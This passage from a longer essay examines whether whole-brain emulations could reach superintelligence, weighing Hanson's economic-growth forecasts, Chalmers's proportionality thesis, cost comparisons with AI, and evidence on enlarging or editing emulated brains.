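Hanson expects an economy of emulations to grow fast enough to supply those extra researchers. In Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), he divides history into ages of foraging, farming and industry. The economy grew steadily during each age, then began growing more than a hundred times faster in less than one doubling time. If this happens again, the world economy will start doubling every month or faster sometime in the next century, after a transition of less than a decade.

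Hanson has made similar forecasts elsewhere. The website for his book on emulations suggests a doubling every few weeks. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later forecast of his, in which the doubling happens every few months or faster and may be caused by a more alien kind of AI.

Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson as saying that growth would speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold, so that the economy would double in a week to a month instead of about 15 years. But dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks.

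These forecasts do not assume any mind is more intelligent than ours. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson writes that machine intelligence "on a human level, if not higher, would do nicely". Factories can already make machines quickly, but it takes about two decades to raise and train a worker. If factories could also make workers, the supply of labour could grow along with the supply of machinery.

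In his Econlib article, Caplan says the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, because something will always be in short supply. One reader replied that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a site with a network connection, and that doubling these every month seems reasonable.

Caplan has the stronger argument, at least for growth that lasts. Chip factories now take years to build. Twelve monthly doublings would make the economy 4,096 times as large, and if its energy use grew in proportion, it would need nearly half the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Monthly doubling therefore could not continue for much more than a year unless the economy could produce far more with the same energy. The historical pattern is also weak evidence because it consists of only two transitions.

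Even if the economy grew this fast, discovery might not keep pace. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson argues that economies now grow mainly through innovation, and uses their doublings as a measure of technical progress. At past rates, human-level AI was about three centuries, or twenty doublings, away. If an emulation economy doubled every month and each doubling still brought as much technical progress, it would reach human-level AI in twenty months. But doublings would bring less progress if the economy grew by building more copies of the same computers, since that takes no new ideas. The three-century estimate also looks far too long now that Genewein and colleagues think human-level AI may be a decade or less away.

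### Whether the researchers would build a better mind

Emulations would have to discover how to build a mind more intelligent than their own to have the indirect reach that Bostrom describes. Chalmers, who doubts that emulation alone leads past the human level, thinks it could help in two ways. Fast emulations might find an extendible method, such as better machine learning, much sooner than biological researchers would. Scientists could also study emulations to learn how intelligence works. In the later reply, Chalmers adds that engineers might copy a brain by brute force and develop the theory afterwards, because emulations are easy to experiment on. Engineers could pause an emulation, disable one circuit and run the same minute again, which nobody can do with a living brain.

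Emulations could probably manage at least the first step. Human researchers have already built AI that surpasses them at some tasks, including a system that produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the power of quantum computers. If people can build a mind that surpasses them at nearly everything, more researchers of the same kind, thinking faster, should do so sooner.

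Emulated AI researchers might not make discoveries much sooner than human researchers. Training a large AI system takes weeks or months on a great many chips, so the emulations would often have to wait for results. Any chips used to run them would also be unavailable for training.

Going much further requires each generation of minds to design a better one. Chalmers argues that this depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that among systems of some suitable kind, an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

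Faster researchers would reach the same result sooner. If human researchers needed ten years for each generation and emulations needed one, the emulations would reach the hundredfold gain in 49 years instead of 490. If the gains kept halving, progress would level off sooner.

Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects among humans. Chalmers suggests that Turing differed only modestly from an average person, yet Turing helped design the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. But this is only one example, and Turing also had training, colleagues and an unusual wartime job.

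The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the improvements might shrink exponentially and approach a limit. Chalmers answered that, by definition, each new generation in the argument is better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the logical objection but doesn't show that such generations will keep appearing, and Chalmers admits he has no conclusive argument that they will.

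A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks compared the intelligence explosion to a "teaching explosion", in which a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher trains a still better one, and so on. No teaching explosion has happened. Chalmers thinks that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the brain would eventually limit any gains. AI designers can choose a new design for each generation, while teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have. A population of unaltered emulations that tried to improve itself through education would face the same limit as the teachers, and would have the designers' freedom only if it built something else.

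Emulations might also decide not to build more intelligent systems. They would have human motives, and many people would not want to create minds that could take their jobs or rule over them. In the original paper, Chalmers considers the most serious kind of obstacle to be that those able to build more intelligent systems might not do so, either because a disaster stops them or because they choose not to.

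### Competition from AI

AI may reach superintelligence before emulations can invent it. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's view that AI will probably get there first even if emulation advances quickly. Engineers who had emulated only part of a brain might already know enough to build neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person.

The 2026 forum analysis that estimated how many chips an emulation would need reaches the same conclusion about timing. Its author expects human-level AI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, while human emulation looks further off. Superintelligent AI could speed up emulation research, but preparing the tissue, testing the method on mice and scanning a human brain would still take at least six months and more likely over a year, during which AI would improve further.

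The author also expects emulations to be far too expensive to compete. One emulation running on 20,000 H100 chips, at $2 per chip per hour, would cost $40,000 an hour. At one to five times brain speed, each hour of its thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000. A senior human professional costs about $200 an hour, and an AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

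At that price, a huge population of researchers would be hard to justify. A thousand emulations running at normal speed all year would cost about $350 billion and, if λ were 0.5, would produce at most 32 times the output of one.

The $40,000 figure depends on uncertain assumptions. The estimated range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips gives $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. That many chips would probably run the copy at less than five times brain speed, which would make each hour of thinking more expensive. But the estimate also assumes that the neurons are simulated in fairly high detail. If a computer could do everything the brain does with the 10¹⁵ operations per second that Carlsmith thought sufficient, it would need about 15 chips and cost $30 an hour. Nobody knows whether a faithful copy of a person could be that efficient.

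Hardware will also get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year. At that rate, an emulation that costs $40,000 an hour now would cost $200 an hour in about thirteen years. But they expect the cost of running a given AI task to fall at least fourfold a year, because AI benefits from better algorithms as well as better chips. Programmers might find cheaper ways to simulate neurons, but if they gave the emulation a more efficient way of thinking, it would no longer be a faithful copy.

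AI also has most of the advantages that make emulation attractive. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, but an unaltered emulation would have only some of them.

| Advantage of digital minds | AI | Unaltered emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Yes | Yes |
| Exact copies and backups | Yes | Yes |
| Moving to a different computer | Yes | Yes |
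| Faster input and output | Can take in several books in seconds | Reads as a person does, at the speed it runs |
| Larger working memory | Grows with the hardware | About four items |
| Sharing what each copy learns | Copies can pool their learning directly | Copies have to explain things to one another |

Emulations might be better at forming new concepts than AI trained on human writing. Genewein and colleagues describe a hypothesis that such AI can only recombine concepts people already have. They doubt that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. Human brains did get there, although it took more than two centuries, so copies of human brains should be able to make similar leaps. Recent AI proofs count somewhat against the hypothesis, but mathematicians had already stated those problems in terms they understood.

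Emulations might still become superintelligent or build something that was, but this evidence makes them unlikely to be first. According to the forum analysis, they would matter mainly if governments stopped AI development for long enough to let emulation catch up, and the chance that this happens and emulations are useful is about 1%.

### Whether a fast civilisation is a superintelligence

If cheap emulations did a century of research in ten years without building a better mind, some definitions would still count the whole population as a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues ask whether a system could reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. They find it hard to deny that millions of very fast human-level AI systems would qualify, even though no single system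 exceeded human level.

The same number of equally able emulated experts, running at 19 times brain speed, could match the ten-year result in one year if thinking took up 95% of those ten years. If it took up 90%, no speed would be quite enough, and they would need better technology, more copies or better ways of working. So even by this definition, the answer would depend on the problem.

Bostrom's standard for collective superintelligence compares a group with the cognitive systems of the early twenty-first century, so an ordinary human civilisation could meet it in a few hundred years by continuing to make progress. Bostrom similarly says that humanity today might approach superintelligence by the standards of the Stone Age. Present-day companies don't qualify, although AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls them strong examples of collective intelligence.

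Hanson uses a similar point to play down the whole subject, arguing that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually make humanity vastly more intelligent anyway. Chalmers replies that this ignores how long it would take. At the past rate of about three points a decade, IQ scores would rise only 90 points in three hundred years, and Chalmers sees little reason to expect culture to make up the difference that quickly. On this view, a population of emulations would be remarkable for how soon it made its discoveries. Yet Chalmers's own definition of intelligence leaves out speed. When another critic pointed out how hard it is to separate speed from intelligence, Chalmers suggested distinguishing faster running from better algorithms and then choosing which to call an increase in intelligence.

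Whether to call fast emulations superintelligent would hardly matter to a rival company or government, since a competitor that did ten years of engineering in one year would probably win either way. It would matter more to anyone checking the emulations' work. With enough time, people could follow any single argument an emulation produced, because a mind like theirs had thought of it, but they might never be able to follow the reasoning of a qualitatively better mind.

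## Altering an emulated brain to make it more intelligent

Speeding up or copying an emulation does not change its design, which is still that of a human brain, but engineers who can run an emulation can also edit it. If their edits reliably made it more intelligent, emulation would become an extendible method, and Chalmers's main reason for doubting that it would lead to greater-than-human intelligence would no longer apply.

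### What software allows that tissue does not

In an emulation, a new connection is just another entry in a file, whereas adding tissue to a living brain is extremely difficult. One contributor to the online discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, who had grown nerve cells from reprogrammed stem cells, explained that using the patient's own cells would prevent rejection, but surgeons would still have to restore the blood supply and get the balance of supporting cells right. The contributor added that many neurons send long fibres to distant regions, so surgeons might have to weave the new fibres through a tangle of old ones.

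Engineers could also adjust the emulation's existing parts. They could make any neuron fire at any moment, or change how much of a chemical messenger it releases or how many receptors it has for one. The same contributor expects changing receptor numbers to give engineers a lot of control over what an emulation finds pleasant or painful, and to allow settings that never occur in a living brain.

An emulation could have a direct link to ordinary software and use a calculator or a database without reading a screen. The link would save time and let the emulation recall formulas exactly. But the link would not enlarge the emulation's working memory, so it could look up a thousand facts in an instant but still think about only a few at a time.

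Engineers could also undo a mistake by reloading the state saved before the change, whereas a surgeon can't put back tissue removed in error. Reloading wouldn't help the copy that went through the failed operation, which may have suffered if emulations are conscious.

### Experiments on thousands of copies

Shulman's 2010 paper on emulations suggests a way to improve a mind without understanding it:

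1. Teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods.
2. Test how well each copy performs.
3. Use the best performers to build the template for the next generation.
4. Delete the rest, which frees their computers for another round.

Engineers could try changes to the brain model that imitate drugs, surgery or genetic differences. Shulman expects most of these changes to leave the emulation mentally impaired or ill, and a few to make it more productive. This trial and error is therefore practical only if engineers can delete the failed emulations and reuse the computing power.

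Trials that start from identical copies of one person could be much smaller than trials on different people. Suppose a simulated drug raises IQ scores by 1.5 points. People's scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, so a trial on ordinary people would need about 1,600 in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the copies' scores varied from run to run with a standard deviation of only 5 points, about 175 copies per group would be enough.

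A large search would also turn up many false successes. If engineers tried 10,000 changes that did nothing and used the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 250 would seem to help by chance. Testing the apparent winners again on fresh copies would remove most of them. Cost is a bigger obstacle. If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run, a one-hour trial with 350 copies costs $14 million.

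An hour is also too short to reveal slow damage. Sotala (2012) warns in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that some modifications could cause problems that only appear later, and recommends testing copies over long periods. A trial in which a copy experiences ten years would take less than four days at a thousand times brain speed, but two years at five times. Fast hardware would therefore help engineers improve emulations as well as use them.

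Small gains could compound. If each round of changes made the emulation 1% more productive, a hundred rounds would make it 2.7 times as productive. Nobody knows whether the gains would continue that long, and some might have harmful side effects. Shulman worries that competition could force companies to adopt changes that raise output but also raise the risk of insanity or alter what the emulation values.

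### What engineers might add or remove

Sotala's paper surveys the advantages digital minds might have over humans. Some, such as speed and copying, need no change to the brain's design, but most of the others do.

Better algorithms might make an emulated brain more intelligent. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which computers became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. An emulation might allow similar gains, but a better program for simulating neurons would only make the emulation cheaper or faster to run. To make it more intelligent, engineers would have to improve the procedures that the neurons carry out, and nobody has worked out what most of those procedures are.

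Engineers might also design new mental modules, parts of the mind that specialise in one kind of information. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code as the visual cortex perceives objects. People see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, although different light reaches their eyes. Someone with a codic cortex might see just as directly that two differently written programs do the same thing. A module like this could give a mind an ability no human has, which is closer to Bostrom's quality superintelligence than anything speed could provide. But it would be much harder to make than a simulated drug.

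Sharing skills may be more practical. Sotala suggests that a mind could pass a skill it had mastered to others as a self-contained module. This would be difficult between different people, whose neurons don't match one for one. Copies of the same person start with the same neurons, so engineers could record how ten years of chemistry had changed one copy's synapses and make the same changes in a copy that had studied law. Programmers have had some success combining separately trained copies of one artificial neural network in this way. In a brain, the two sets of changes might interfere with each other. If they didn't, one emulation could have many professions without spending centuries learning them.

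Editing motivation would be risky. An emulation that never got bored could work longer, but Sotala also describes minds that change themselves so that they only seem to be achieving their goals. For example, an emulation might relieve its grief by making itself believe that its dead friends were still alive, and afterwards it might not want to undo the change.

### Why evolution has not already made the improvements

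Human brains have always varied, so if some small change made people more intelligent without any drawback, somebody would probably have been born with it long ago, and it would have spread. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) therefore ask of any proposed enhancement why, if it is such a good idea, we have not evolved it already. They advise great caution if nobody can think of a plausible answer, because the change may have an unnoticed drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer: changed trade-offs, differing values and evolutionary restrictions.

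An emulated brain could be enlarged without the biological drawbacks of a larger brain, because it would not need food or have to fit through a birth canal. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns about 60%. A brain 50% larger would therefore raise an adult's energy needs by roughly 10%, which matters little when food is plentiful but could be fatal in a famine. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, and growing the brain for longer after birth would have kept children helpless for longer. The owners of an emulation would have to pay for more chips and electricity, but they could decide whether the extra intelligence was worth the money.

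Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), updating the paper in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest improving abstract thought by sacrificing cortex that handles smell, planning movements or navigating by landmarks. An emulated mathematician in a virtual office could do without these abilities more easily than a living person. But the 2008 paper notes that the brain seems to handle numbers with circuits closely linked to those for spatial thinking, so removing the mathematician's sense of direction might also damage their mathematical ability.

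Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and these are often not the traits an employer or a scientist wants. Sotala mentions the theory that people evolved to be too confident of success because confidence attracts allies. If that is right, natural selection could have preserved the bias even though it leads to false beliefs, and a researcher might be better off without it. It is harder to say whether removing boredom would help, because boredom interrupts useful work but also makes people abandon work that is getting nowhere. A mathematician who could not get bored might spend a subjective century on a hopeless proof.

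Evolutionary restrictions are limits on what natural selection could do or has had time to do. It could not build silicon chips into the brain, for example. It also tends not to make a large, helpful change when every small step toward it is harmful. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix. People might be healthier without one, but a slightly smaller appendix gets infected more often, so evolution may be unable to shrink it away gradually. Just as a surgeon can remove the appendix in one operation, engineers could make several changes to an emulation at once, even if each would be harmful on its own.

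Evolution has also had little time to improve some abilities. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to spread from one person in ten thousand to half the population. People have been writing for only about 220 generations, so it would be surprising if human brains were already as good as they could be at reading, let alone at algebra or programming.

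All three answers apply to an emulation at least as well as to a living person, so the evolutionary argument is a poor reason to think that no improvements exist, though it is a better reason to doubt that any particular change is safe. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that a change can pass their test and still not work, and that some changes don't pass it. A drug that reduced the need for sleep doesn't pass, for example, because scientists still disagree about what sleep is for.

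### What brain size predicts

An emulated brain would not be limited by the size of a skull or the supply of food, and the most obvious way to use that freedom is to add neurons. People with bigger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, but the link has looked weaker as studies have grown larger.

| Study | People | Correlation between brain volume and test scores |
|---|---|---|
| First study with brain scans, 1991 | 40 | 0.51 |
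| Combined analysis, 2003 | 858 | 0.37 |
| Combined analysis, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.29 or 0.33, depending on corrections |
| Combined analysis, 2015 | About 8,000 | 0.24 |
| Single large study, 2019 | 13,608 | 0.19 |
| Combined analysis, 2022 | Over 26,000 | 0.24 |

Nave, Jung and colleagues published the analysis plan for their 2019 study, *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, in advance and controlled for sex, age, height, social background and ancestry. They also write that the early figures were probably high because researchers were less likely to publish weak results. In the 2015 analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, the correlation was 0.30 in published reports but only 0.17 in unpublished ones.

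However, Nave and colleagues relied mainly on a 13-question test with a two-minute limit, and a crude test makes the correlation between brain volume and intelligence look weaker than it is. A later study of 18,426 people from the same British database found a correlation of 0.276, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, tried many reasonable ways of combining the evidence. Most gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s, and the full range was 0.10 to 0.37.

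IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so with a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should score about 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points above average. A correlation of 0.19 gives 2.9 points. One standard deviation of brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average volume, so doubling the volume would add about ten standard deviations. If the relationship stayed linear, that would add about 36 IQ points, using the higher correlation.

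There is little reason to trust that last figure. No healthy person has a brain ten standard deviations larger than average, so the studies have no data on brains of that size. Volume also explains only about 6% of the variation in scores, and some of the correlation may come from factors such as good nutrition that increase both brain size and test scores. On average, men have substantially larger brains than women but differ little or not at all in intelligence, probably because differences in structure and connections make up for size. The people in these studies also grew up with their extra tissue, which is very different from adding it to an adult brain.

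Comparing species is more encouraging. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated neuron numbers by dissolving brains into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. She found that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for its weight. Primate brains can have more neurons without the neurons being much larger, whereas rodent neurons get larger as they become more numerous. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would weigh about 35 kilograms.

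Great apes have roughly a third as many neurons as people do. If evolution got from an ape's mind to a human one mainly by adding more of the same cells, engineers might get well beyond a human mind by adding still more to an emulation. But human ancestors also changed in other ways, such as acquiring language and a long childhood. The location of the neurons matters too. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to coordinate movement. Its cortex has only about a third as many as a human cortex.

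### Limits on neurons made of flesh

Some scientists think biological brains can't get much better because neurons are already close to their physical limits. Making neurons smaller would fit more of them into the skull, but small neurons are noisy. A nerve fibre fires when channels in its membrane open and let charged atoms through, and these channels sometimes open at random. In 2005 Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated that in fibres thinner than about 100 nanometres, one channel opening by chance can make the fibre fire when it shouldn't. The thinnest fibres in brains are about this thick.

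Making the brain larger causes delays instead. If a brain doubled in width, signals would have to travel twice as far, so its fibres would have to carry them twice as fast to keep the delay the same. In fibres without an insulating sheath, speed rises only with the square root of the diameter, so they would need to be four times as thick, with sixteen times the cross-section. Insulated fibres would need only twice the thickness and four times the cross-section, but the extra wiring would still fill much of the new space.

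These limits are a reason for optimism about emulations. They help to explain why evolution didn't make human brains more intelligent, and they don't apply to software, where connections take up no room in a skull and engineers choose the noise and delay. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues more generally that the brain's limits on cell count, energy, signalling speed and reliability need not apply to other thinking systems. But the rest of the brain evolved to work with its present noise and delays, so removing them might disrupt how it works.

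Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to the limits of what is physically possible. Walsh agrees that human intelligence need not be close to its limit, but sees little reason to assume that the limit is far above us. Limits might come from complexity as well as physics. Walsh compares them to Dunbar's number, an estimate, based on primate brain sizes, that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. Nobody has found such a limit for intelligence, but a mind with ten times as many neurons might still turn out to be much less than ten times as capable.

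### Why improvements may be hard to find

Being able to make several changes at once helps only if engineers know which ones to combine. With 100 possible changes, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 3.9 million sets of four. Even a million copies could not try every set of four, and a real brain model would have far more than 100 settings to change. Engineers would need a theory of how the brain's parts work together to choose among the combinations. Emulation is appealing because it lets them copy a brain without such a theory.

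A useful theory of general intelligence may not exist. Sotala discusses the possibility that general intelligence is a collection of separate tricks that evolution added one by one, rather than something a few general principles could explain. Improving such a mind could be slow. Experiments on emulations might rapidly advance our understanding of the brain, but nobody can say how much of that understanding would lead to greater intelligence.

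Making an emulation more intelligent could also change its personality. Sedatives and antidepressants affect memory and mood, and making somebody much more intelligent would presumably take a far larger change. The result might be brilliant but indifferent to everything the original cared about. An emulation would probably survive many alterations, much as people survive small strokes, but improving it would be much harder.

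New neurons would also be useless at first. A baby has nearly all its neurons at birth but needs many years to learn to use them. An adult emulation with an extra billion neurons might need as long as a child does to connect them usefully. At a thousand times the speed of a biological brain, twenty years of development would take about a week, but at five times it would take four years. The adult's synapses may also have become too stable for the brain to use the new cells. Engineers could try making the synapses as changeable as a child's, but this could overwrite what the adult already knows.

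AI may be easier to improve than an emulated brain. Sotala notes that programmers can design an AI to be easy to understand and modify, while people who upload a brain before they understand it may struggle to change it. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, adds that an AI could work directly with high-level ideas, without simulating billions of neurons firing. He expects AI to use different and possibly much faster methods, unless the human way of thinking is the best or the easiest to build.

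### When an altered emulation is no longer an emulation

The contributor who described the difficulty of brain grafts thinks emulations would be easy to improve and argues that they would therefore disappear almost as soon as they arrived. Employers would want workers with better focus and faster links to other software, and an emulation that controlled its own design would probably want improvements too. These changes would turn emulations into "neuromorphic" minds, which are based on the brain but are no longer copies of one. Hanson assumes in his forecasts that only small adjustments will work, in which case emulations could dominate the economy for some time.

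Sandberg and Bostrom's definition requires an emulation to follow the same update rule as the brain it copies. Training changes the emulation's state but not the rule, so a copy with two centuries of practice still counts. Adding neurons or changing how synapses strengthen alters the rule. This standard is a little too strict, because it excludes a copy given simulated caffeine, even though a person who drinks coffee still has a human brain. A more sensible test is whether a living human brain could have got into the same condition. By that test, the best of a million differently educated copies is evidence of what emulation can do, while a copy with a codic cortex shows what brain designers can do.

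Attached software raises a similar problem. The same contributor suggests that once the links are fast enough, people should judge the emulation and its tools as one system. To find out where that system's intelligence comes from, engineers could replace the emulated person with a simple program and measure how much worse the system performs. An emulated chess player with a direct link to a modern chess program would beat every human, but so would the chess program alone. Finney made the same objection to Bostrom's uploaded poodles, whose intelligence would belong to the program they were running.

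Vinge allowed that a "cleverly rewired" dog might be different from one that was merely fast, but whoever did the rewiring would have to know how to make the dog more intelligent. Someone who could turn a dog's brain into one as capable as a physicist's would probably know enough to build such a mind from scratch. Shulman's trial-and-error experiments are the main exception, because they could improve a copied brain that nobody understood well enough to design.
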